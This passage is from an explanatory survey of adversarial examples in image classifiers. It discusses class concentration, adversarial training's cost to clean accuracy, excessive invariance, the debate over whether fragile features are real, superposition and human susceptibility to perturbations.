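Shafahi and colleagues accept that the bound may not limit resistance when classes are concentrated. They also tested whether having more pixels in itself makes images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and they prove that this doesn't change the best achievable resistance, relative to the size of the image. But ordinary training produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, so the training caused the added fragility. They then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of inputs. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their size, and that the question in their paper's title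 is ill-posed.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reach the opposite result in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They prove that a resistant classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This is not sufficient, because two classes might concentrate in the same place. If the classes are also well separated, a resistant classifier exists, although the proof gives no practical way to train it. They cite human vision as a reason to think that photographs meet these conditions.

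Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated image classes are. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had the same volume as one covering 45% of the range in each dimension. At 96 × 96 pixels, the figure was about 5%. The exact values are uncertain because the method needs about 30,000 images per class, and they produced most of these by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. This uncertainty hardly matters, because the classes are so concentrated that the theorem's guarantee is far below zero at the perturbation sizes that fool real networks.

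They then attacked networks trained on the same pictures at different resolutions. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet50 on 90% of the seed images took a typical change of 4.0 levels per value at 64 × 64 pixels and 1.7 at 400 × 400. So attacks do get easier as images get larger, although the theorem that seemed to explain this doesn't apply. The cause could lie in the images, the design of the networks or both. Nobody has proved that oversensitivity is unavoidable for real photographs, so a better classifier might not have this fault.

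### Errors among ordinary images

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) looked for classifier errors on pictures that could have been part of the training set. This avoids another possible objection to adversarial examples, which is that their pixel patterns never occur in real pictures. The researchers used computer graphics to make about 500,000 pictures of objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera position and lighting at random within fixed limits. Starting from a correctly classified picture, a search program then made small changes to the camera or the lights, always within the same limits.

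| Network | Found an error by moving the camera | Average camera change | Found an error by changing the lights | Average lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

The changes are percentages of the range of possible settings. The anti-aliased network uses the blurring that Azulay and Weiss also tested against one-pixel shifts. It did better than ResNet18 but still failed often.

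These figures are less alarming beside the networks' ordinary accuracy. On random new views of the same objects, ResNet18 was right 75% of the time and the vision transformer 58%. The misclassified views showed no clear pattern and were spread over the whole range of camera positions. When a quarter of all views are misclassified and spread this widely, many correctly classified views will have a misclassified one nearby. The search locates these errors, but a user who takes pictures at random still meets them 25% of the time with ResNet18, the same rate the ordinary test had already shown.

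Some of the changes may also be visible. Cameras stood between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre of the scene. If 1.8% refers to the full width of that space, the camera moved about 0.3 units. That would turn the view by about 2 degrees from the farthest position and by as much as 30 degrees from the nearest. Madan and colleagues call the changes subtle, and their printed examples do look subtle, but they report no test with human viewers.

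Their simplest experiment is closer to oversensitivity proper, because the networks were almost perfect on ordinary data. Every coordinate of a point lay between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. Networks with more than 99% accuracy still had errors within these ranges near almost every correctly classified point. More data eventually removed the errors, but going from 20 to 100 coordinates multiplied the amount needed by almost 100. With 500 coordinates, 10 million points weren't enough. Madan and colleagues also found that adding 20,000 of these errors to a training set of 100,000 points made no difference.

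Nearby errors and frequent errors are therefore different faults, and a network can have the first without the second.

ImageNet-A, the set of 7,500 unaltered photographs described earlier, was designed to cause frequent errors. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 networks gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, so similar networks score low partly because of this selection. The photographs are useful for showing what causes the errors. One network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin. In another error, a network labelled a black and white dragonfly "skunk". Networks also associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. In these cases the network relied on colour, texture or background rather than on the object itself.

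Most of these errors aren't oversensitivity, since they don't involve a small change. One exception is a video of a swimming alligator, in which similar successive frames were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Scores on ImageNet-A have since risen from about 2% to levels once typical of easy photographs. OpenAI reported 77% for CLIP in 2021, and Google reported 90% for CoCa in 2022. Both models learned from very large collections of captioned web images. Even so, CLIP is still easy to fool with computed perturbations. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly improved a network's score on ImageNet-A. If oversensitivity were the main cause of errors on such unusual photographs, accuracy on them and resistance to invisible changes should have improved together.

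### What adversarial training does to ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training gives the most direct test of whether oversensitivity causes everyday errors, because it reduces the sensitivity on purpose. At each step, a program takes a batch of training images, computes perturbations against the network in its current state and adjusts the network to give the perturbed images their original labels. The network's parameters θ should make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training images:

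the maximum of J(θ, x + r, y) over all perturbations r within the limit

Ordinary training minimises J(θ, x, y), the loss on the unaltered image. Adversarial training minimises the maximum loss that a small perturbation of the image can cause. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so FGSM or projected gradient descent is used to approximate it. The perturbations must be recomputed as the network changes, so training takes several times more computation when each attack takes many steps.

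Early results suggested that adversarial training might also help on clean images. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images of digits, and its error rate on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the network made 84 mistakes instead of 94, a difference that could easily be chance.

Accuracy fell on harder images. When Madry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against projected gradient descent with a limit of 8/255, accuracy on clean photographs dropped from about 95% to 87%, which means more than twice as many mistakes. This is partly because the network can no longer rely on any clue that a permitted perturbation could erase, even if the clue is dependable in ordinary photographs.

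The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% on clean photographs with a very large network and a huge number of computer-generated training images, while comparable ordinary networks score 96% or more. The gap is larger on ImageNet. A large Swin transformer that Liu and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 in 2023 scored about 79%, compared with about 86% for the same design after ordinary training. These results make it unlikely that oversensitivity causes many mistakes on clean images. If it did, reducing it should have lowered the error rate.

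### Fog, blur and noise

Results are more favourable for damaged images. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 15 standard kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved the average score. Adversarial training did better on every kind of blur, and noise training did better on noise. Noise training also gave moderate protection against computed perturbations. It had given none in the 2014 digit experiment, but the perturbations there were far larger.

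Both methods reduced accuracy in severe fog and at low contrast. At the strongest contrast reduction, the ordinary network was right on 85.7% of images and the adversarially trained one on 55.3%. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) notes a similar failure on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained network scored worse on low-contrast images than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

A likely explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a dog and the grass behind it normally differ by 40 brightness levels, reducing the contrast to a tenth leaves a difference of four. A network trained to ignore any change of up to eight levels has learned to ignore differences that small.

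Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained network for ImageNet, but they compared an ordinary Inception v3 with one trained on noisy images. The table gives each network's accuracy, averaged over the five levels of severity.

| Damage to the image | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise, then saved as JPEG | 36.6% | 40.3% |
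| Out-of-focus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Blur as through rough glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The second row is one of the strongest examples of oversensitivity without an attacker. The pictures in the first two rows contain the same kind of noise, and people find it hard to see any difference after compression. But compression removed most of the benefit of noise training. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, so at least 47% of the pictures went from right to wrong. For one picture, the network was 99% confident in "space shuttle" before compression and 52% confident in "submarine" afterwards.

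This flip rate is far higher than the rates for compressing ordinary photographs, probably for two reasons. The pictures already had heavy, visible noise, and the network had apparently learned to cope with the exact pattern its training program generated. The ordinary network lost less than four percentage points on average. So training can make a classifier insensitive to one disturbance but leave it highly sensitive to a slightly different one.

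### When insensitivity goes too far

Results on low-contrast images are one sign that a classifier can become too insensitive. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed that training against perturbations can make a classifier excessively invariant, so that its answer stays the same when the right answer has changed.

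A classifier that gives every image the same label is useless, even though no perturbation can change its answer. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Small changes to a pixel then rarely matter, because few pixels in these images are close to 0.5. But if someone draws a 4 with every stroke except the upright one just too faint to cross the threshold, those faint strokes vanish, and the classifier receives the same picture as it would for a 1 with the same upright stroke.

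To test existing classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues needed small alterations that turned one digit into another. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it. Tramèr and colleagues later used the same method and showed the results to 40 people. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label for 21 of 100 digits, and with a limit of 0.4, for 37. Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often classifiers gave the new label to the digits that people had relabelled.

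| Classifier | Agreed with people, limit 0.3 | Agreed with people, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, maximum norm of 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which compares black and white versions | 0% | 8% |

The samples of digits are small, but the differences are large, and all the resistant classifiers did worse than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against perturbations of increasing size. The larger the perturbations in training, the less often the network detected that a digit had become a different one.

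Tramèr and colleagues use a made-up task to explain why such classifiers still score well on ordinary test digits. Each example has one decisive feature, either +½ or −½, whose sign determines the right answer. A second feature, either +1 or −1, has the same sign in nearly every example of a tidy dataset but in barely more than half elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores almost perfectly on the dataset. No change of 0.99 or less to any value can alter its answer, so it is extremely robust by the usual measure. But a change of just over ½ to the first feature reverses the right answer, and the classifier still gives the old one. A comparable feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 fairly well there and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel.

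One remedy is to vary the training images in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, which makes such misleading features less useful. Rotating and shifting the digits during training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

These limits allow changes far too large to be imperceptible, since 0.3 is 77 levels out of 255. A change that people can't see doesn't affect how they label a picture, so in principle a classifier can resist invisible changes without excessive invariance. In practice, the training also affects how a network responds to changes larger than the limit. Digit networks trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1, or about 25 levels, were more likely than ordinary ones to miss the larger edits.

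The safe limit is lower for photographs than for digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels and made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains. They also cite attempts to make CIFAR-10 classifiers resist changes of 32 levels, although other researchers had shown that changes of that size can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Small objects are a particular problem for limits on the Euclidean norm, because changing only a few pixels can cover or replace them. A classifier that ignored every change of that total size could miss the object.

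## What does the sensitivity show about what classifiers have learned?

Invisible perturbations might matter even if they never occurred in nature, because they could reveal how a classifier gets its right answers. A classifier with a good test score may have learned what makes something a picture of a panda, or it may use something else that usually appears with pandas in photographs.

### The Potemkin village

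Goodfellow and colleagues drew the harsher conclusion in 2014. They wrote that even classifiers with excellent test scores do not learn "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that pass for houses from a distance. It works on natural images, but images that are improbable in nature expose it as a fake. The argument can be set out in four steps:

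1. Whether a picture shows a panda does not depend on brightness changes of about one level per pixel.
2. A classifier that had learned what makes it a picture of a panda would therefore ignore such changes.
3. GoogLeNet changes its answer to "gibbon".
4. So its correct answers on ordinary panda photographs come from something other than the concept.

An 8-bit image discards all brightness differences finer than one level, so "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that it isn't rational for a classifier to respond to a perturbation that stays below that limit at every pixel. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, later compared classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language.

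One objection is that a classifier only has to be competent on the inputs that occur. A greengrocer who judges avocados by their colour does the job well as long as colour and ripeness go together, even if a painted avocado would reveal the method's flaw, because painted avocados don't occur in practice. Clever Hans's method, by contrast, failed in an ordinary situation, when the questioner didn't know the answer. Critics of classifiers need to show a similar failure on natural images rather than perturbed ones.

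The fourth step is also too strong. A classifier might use a panda's shape together with some fragile clue, and the perturbation might change that clue enough to outweigh the shape. The wrong answer would then show that the classifier relies on something besides the concept, but not that it has learned nothing of the concept. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves note that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists perturbations. When they trained one adversarially, its weights became more localised and easier to interpret. The Potemkin argument does not establish what the fragile clue is or whether it has any connection with pandas.

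### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the fragile clues are real patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs, although people don't use them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, coded as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

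the average of y·f(x) is above zero

and robustly useful if it stays so when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation r for each image:

the average of the lowest y·f(x + r) is above zero

Suppose one feature favours the right class by 0.8 on average, and a permitted perturbation can shift it by 0.1. An attacker can only reduce it to 0.7. A second feature favours the right class by 0.3 on average, but a permitted perturbation can shift it by 0.5. This second feature is good evidence on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can push it to −0.2, where it favours the wrong class. Ordinary training favours features only for how well they predict the label, so a classifier will use both.

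To test whether such fragile features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They picked a new class for each training image and computed a small perturbation that made the network choose it.
3. They gave the perturbed image the new class as its label, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "frog".
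4. They trained a second network from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary, unperturbed photographs with correct labels.

They picked the new classes at random in one version, so what a person sees in an image doesn't help predict its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule to replace each class with another, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned only what people see in these images would call all dogs frogs and get almost every test photograph wrong.

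The second network did far better than that. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.5, which typically changes each color value by 2.3 levels out of 255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

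The fixed-rule version is the better evidence for fragile features. The visible content of its images pointed to the wrong classes, so whatever the second network learned about the right ones must have come from the perturbations. It also had to apply to new, unaltered photographs. If perturbations exploited only accidental flaws in the first network, the second could not have learned anything from them about recognizing real frogs.

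The result also suggests why many adversarial examples transfer to other models. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

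### Do the patterns come from the data or the network?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a classifier that could use only ten such features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label images, so robust features may explain part of the 63.3%. On the fixed-rule images it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that fragile patterns plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

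Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test images right, and used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, keeping the wrong labels. The new network got 49.7% of test images right. Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes carry information about how it classifies. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog, for example, the new one can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs.

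So learning from mislabelled images doesn't prove that the images contain invisible patterns. Wallace's images were unaltered, and the network could have learned from visible clues such as a green background. In the fixed-rule experiment, however, visible clues led to the wrong class. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that the second network learned the first one's features, and say that this is what they had claimed.

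*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) makes the most important qualification. Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes an image towards the wrong class for one network and towards the correct class for ten others trained in the same way. The attack almost never fooled a new network, and a new network trained on images made with it learned almost nothing about the right classes. Both attacks in the table below changed pixel values by at most 8 levels, and the last column uses the fixed-rule labels.

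| Attack | Fooled the target network | Fooled a new network | Accuracy after training on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (projected gradient descent) | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

An adversarial example can therefore exploit a pattern in the photographs or a flaw in one particular network. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say they never meant to rule out flaws. They claim that the fragile patterns would remain even if all the flaws were removed.

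Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. He trained one to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ranged from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. The network was still resistant after a single pass through the training images. Once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image, so memorising the wrong labels caused the fragility.

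Crawford and colleagues measured how often a standard attack exploits each weakness. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network, each from a different random start, and compared the copies' average output before and after a successful attack on the original. If the output hardly changed, they counted the perturbation as a flaw specific to the attacked network. The range in each row comes from stricter and looser cutoffs for how much the output could change.

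| Largest change per value | Successful attacks that exploited a network-specific flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 level | 23–64% |
| 3 levels | 14–40% |
| 5 levels | 0.3–15% |
| 8 levels | 0–0.2% |

When changes are limited to one level, which nobody could see, a large share of successful attacks may thus reveal little about the photographs. Such flaws are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues built perturbations to exploit them and then slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured the images, the network returned to the right answer 86% of the time. Perturbations from a standard attack kept their effect in 95% of cases. These tests allowed changes of up to 16 levels, rather than one.

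### Can changing the training images make a network resistant?

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the responses in its last layer before the output when it was given a training photograph. They then started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same responses. The adjusted image keeps mainly the patterns that the adversarially trained network uses. They trained a new network on a full set of such images in the ordinary way, and it became partly resistant to attack even though its training included no adversarial examples.

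Crawford and colleagues' replication gives an idea of how far this goes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | Changes up to 3 levels | Changes up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on the filtered images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Changing the images clearly helped against small perturbations, so the data play a part. But almost all the protection was gone against perturbations of 8 levels. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks on the network at that size used patterns that its retrained copies shared. Their explanation is that robust features are themselves made up of many fragile ones, so ordinary training can find the fragile ones again.

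Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the fragile patterns are generally useful. They trained networks on images that contained only these patterns, using several methods, some of which needed no labels, such as training a diffusion model to remove noise from pictures. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On small photographs in 200 classes, training with labels gave 64.5% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, but the diffusion model gave only 14.1%. With the robust patterns, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

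Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The patterns are real, but this limits their usefulness. Without labels, little in the training pushes a network to learn a pattern too faint to matter for describing the picture, even if that pattern predicts the class well.

### Patterns made by the classifier

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the choice between real patterns and random noise leaves out artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as the Doppler effect. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. Someone who concluded that the horn itself had changed would be wrong, but someone who understands the effect can use the drop to work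 out the train's speed.

Buckner's closest parallel is the Gibbs phenomenon. When smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, their sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height there. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone time the beats but cause serious errors for someone calibrating a pacemaker's voltage. A classifier also transforms its input many times, and these transformations could similarly produce patterns that predict the right label on natural photographs.

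He connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't use past observations to decide which word to use in predictions. W. V. Quine's answer was that evolution has shaped people to notice the properties worth tracking. Classifiers haven't been through that evolution. A person's idea of a panda and a network's rule for "panda" can agree on every natural photograph and differ only on perturbed ones, so testing on natural photographs can't distinguish them. Nakkiran makes a related point about the definition of features, that for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one with the same values on all natural images.

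Buckner doesn't conclude that the network's rule is worse. Some birds have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that people can't. The fragile patterns in photographs could also be real but invisible to us. He suggests running very different methods on the same data, and trusting a pattern more if all of them find it. By that test the evidence is mixed. The patterns reappear when researchers retrain a network or change its design, but Li and colleagues found that they lose most of their usefulness when a network is trained without labels. This suggests that the patterns are more likely to be artefacts, though a pattern can depend on the method that finds it and still be in the data.

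Buckner describes a proposal by Goh for features that combine a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one, much as "grue" combines green and blue. These suspicious features can be ruled out as the main explanation. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-rule images would have connected the useful part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photographs.

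### Too many features for too few units

A more recent explanation looks at how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 512 units can represent more than 512 features if each feature is a direction, or combination of units, and the directions are allowed to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it. If feature j has activation aⱼ and direction vⱼ of length 1, the network's reading of it is

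aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i

Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. A natural image might fully activate three of them, which adds at most 0.3 to the feature's reading. An attacker could activate all 100 by 0.1 each and add 1.0, as much as if the feature itself were fully present. The perturbation would look like noise to a person because it contains traces of many unrelated things.

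Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, makes networks easier to attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they used small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarially trained versions seem to have less superposition, judging by how well a second network could break their responses down into separate features. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real classifier to see whether its resistance to attack changed.

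Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which perturbation should do most harm in small networks of this kind. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 means the same direction. This match is limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the networks were linear. The best perturbation in a linear network follows directly from its weights, so a competent attack should find it whatever the cause. The results on transfer are more informative. As networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%.

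Stevinson and colleagues also controlled superposition in image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. In classifiers that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, this layer had between 20 and 100 units, and having fewer units forced the classes to overlap more. They report that successful attacks on these classifiers had the structure expected from the overlaps.

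Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. The earlier experiments with tilted decision boundaries support the claim that it isn't necessary, since a linear classifier that only separates 3s from 7s doesn't have many features to store. Superposition would also explain how a perturbation can be partly a real pattern and partly an artefact. The perturbation may activate useful features, while their effect on the wrong class comes from how the network packs them together.

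### Do people have the same weakness?

If these perturbations affected people too, it would be hard to argue that being affected shows a lack of understanding. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring at the edge of human vision, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short visual processing. The person then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

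The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 levels and were visible. To check that the perturbations didn't just make the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. The table shows how many people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than in each comparison.

| Pictures | People tested | Lower than on clean pictures | Lower than with the upside-down perturbation |
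|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two-thirds of people did worse on the adversarial pictures than on the upside-down ones, compared with the half or so expected if only the amount of noise mattered. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the class the perturbation favoured more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, though the effect was significant only when they answered quickly.

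The counts show that the effect is fairly common, but they don't measure its size. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, calls the effect small and finds it less surprising because the changes are visible. He also wants further controls for other kinds of distortion, such as blur. People given unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

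Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) asked people to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. The first experiment used visibly strange patterns that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. People chose between the computer's label and a random alternative, and picked the computer's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that people can see some of the resemblances that networks respond to, but it doesn't show that people are fooled. Buckner explains that Zhou and Firestone distinguish what something looks like from what it looks like it is. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Borji notes that later studies reached contradictory results on how well people and networks agree.

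*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), by Veerabadran and colleagues, comes closest to testing invisible changes. They made two perturbed copies of the same photograph, so that a network would classify one as a cat and the other as a truck, for example. They then asked people which copy looked more like a cat, though neither did. People chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels. The test can pick up a very weak influence because it forces a choice between two nearly identical pictures. A network confidently misclassifies such pictures, while a person still sees the original object.

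So human vision shows a faint trace of the weakness. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers can follow a network's gradient but not a brain's. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people might be vulnerable to other perturbations that nobody knows how to compute. But the missing gradient explains only part of the difference, because their perturbations also fooled two networks that weren't used to make them, between 57% and 89% of the time. Optical illusions don't show that people are as easily fooled as networks either. Borji points out that illusions take skill to design, while one step along the gradient fools a network on many ordinary photographs.

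### Which explanation gives users a reason to act?

The predictive patterns are the clearest reason the sensitivity matters without an attacker, because they concern the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. If some of that accuracy depends on patterns too faint to see, a new camera, file format or image-processing program could remove them without visibly changing the pictures. The noise-trained network that lost most of its accuracy when noisy pictures were converted to JPEGs is an extreme example of this dependence. Anyone who changes how images reach a classifier should therefore measure its accuracy again on images from the new source. The mislabelled-image experiment shows that a network can learn from such patterns, but nobody has yet measured how much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy depends on them.

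The same patterns are a reason for caution with tools that explain a classifier's answer by highlighting part of the image. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network uses patterns people can't see, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A doctor who sees a heat map over a tumour shouldn't assume the tumour's visible shape produced the answer.

Buckner's argument matters most to scientists who treat a classifier's output as evidence about the world, because they may mistake a side effect of the method for a discovery. They can check the result using a different kind of method. Someone who only needs photographs sorted correctly can use an artefact as long as it keeps predicting the right label. That person has even less reason to act on flaws specific to one network, because finding them takes a computed perturbation and a slight crop usually undoes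 the damage. The Potemkin argument alone doesn't show that a classifier will fail on any particular natural photograph.

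## Can an optimisation process find such images without anyone intending harm?

An optimisation process can find imperceptible adversarial examples without anyone intending harm. Disturbances that nobody chose almost never point in a harmful direction, but that argument doesn't apply to a program that adjusts an image to raise a classifier's score, because it follows the same gradient as an attacker. Researchers have seen such programs exploit learned scorers in image editing, image generation, engineering design and robot training. In most of these cases a person can easily see what went wrong, and only a few involve invisible or nearly invisible changes.

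### Turning a photograph into a "goldfish"

In a programming tutorial, Athalye builds an attack by repeating two lines, where x is the original photograph and x̂ the altered one:

x̂ ← x̂ + α·∇log P(chosen class | x̂)

x̂ ← clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε)

The first line makes the chosen class more probable, and the second limits the change to ε, as in the basic iterative method. Someone who wanted a program to turn a photograph into a picture of a goldfish could use the first line unchanged but would leave out the second, because the picture has to change by more than ε.

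Suppose that only two classes matter, "goldfish" and the correct class, and that raising the "goldfish" score by 5 relative to the other raises the confidence in "goldfish" from 5% to 88%, as in Karpathy's example. Suppose also that the difference between the two scores is linear in the 150,528 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, and that the entries of its gradient follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.01. The table compares FGSM aimed at "goldfish" with ten steps of plain gradient ascent.

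| | FGSM | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fool the classifier | Make a picture of a goldfish |
| Change to each value | Same size, with the gradient's sign | Proportional to the gradient |
| Steps | 1 | 10, each adding 0.5 to the difference |
| Typical change per value | 1.06 levels out of 255 | 0.85 levels |
| Largest change | 1.06 levels | About 4 levels |

Either way, the photograph looks the same as before and the classifier is 88% confident that it shows a goldfish.

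The gradient-ascent program has no rule that stops it after ten steps. If the scores stayed linear, the typical change would be 8.5 levels after 100 steps and 85 levels after 1,000. An attacker keeps the change small on purpose, but a program without a limit can continue past the point where the change is invisible, until the picture is visibly altered but still shows no goldfish.

### Changes that people can hardly see

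Some users ask for a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to an input that would have altered the classifier's decision. For a rejected loan application, it might be a slightly higher income. For a photograph of a bird, users would hope to see a change to the bird. But *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) points out that counterfactual explanations of image classifiers are the same thing as adversarial perturbations. In an example from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), an ordinary classifier became very confident in the requested class although the picture had gained only fine-grained noise. The only harm is a useless explanation, since nobody relies on the altered picture's label.

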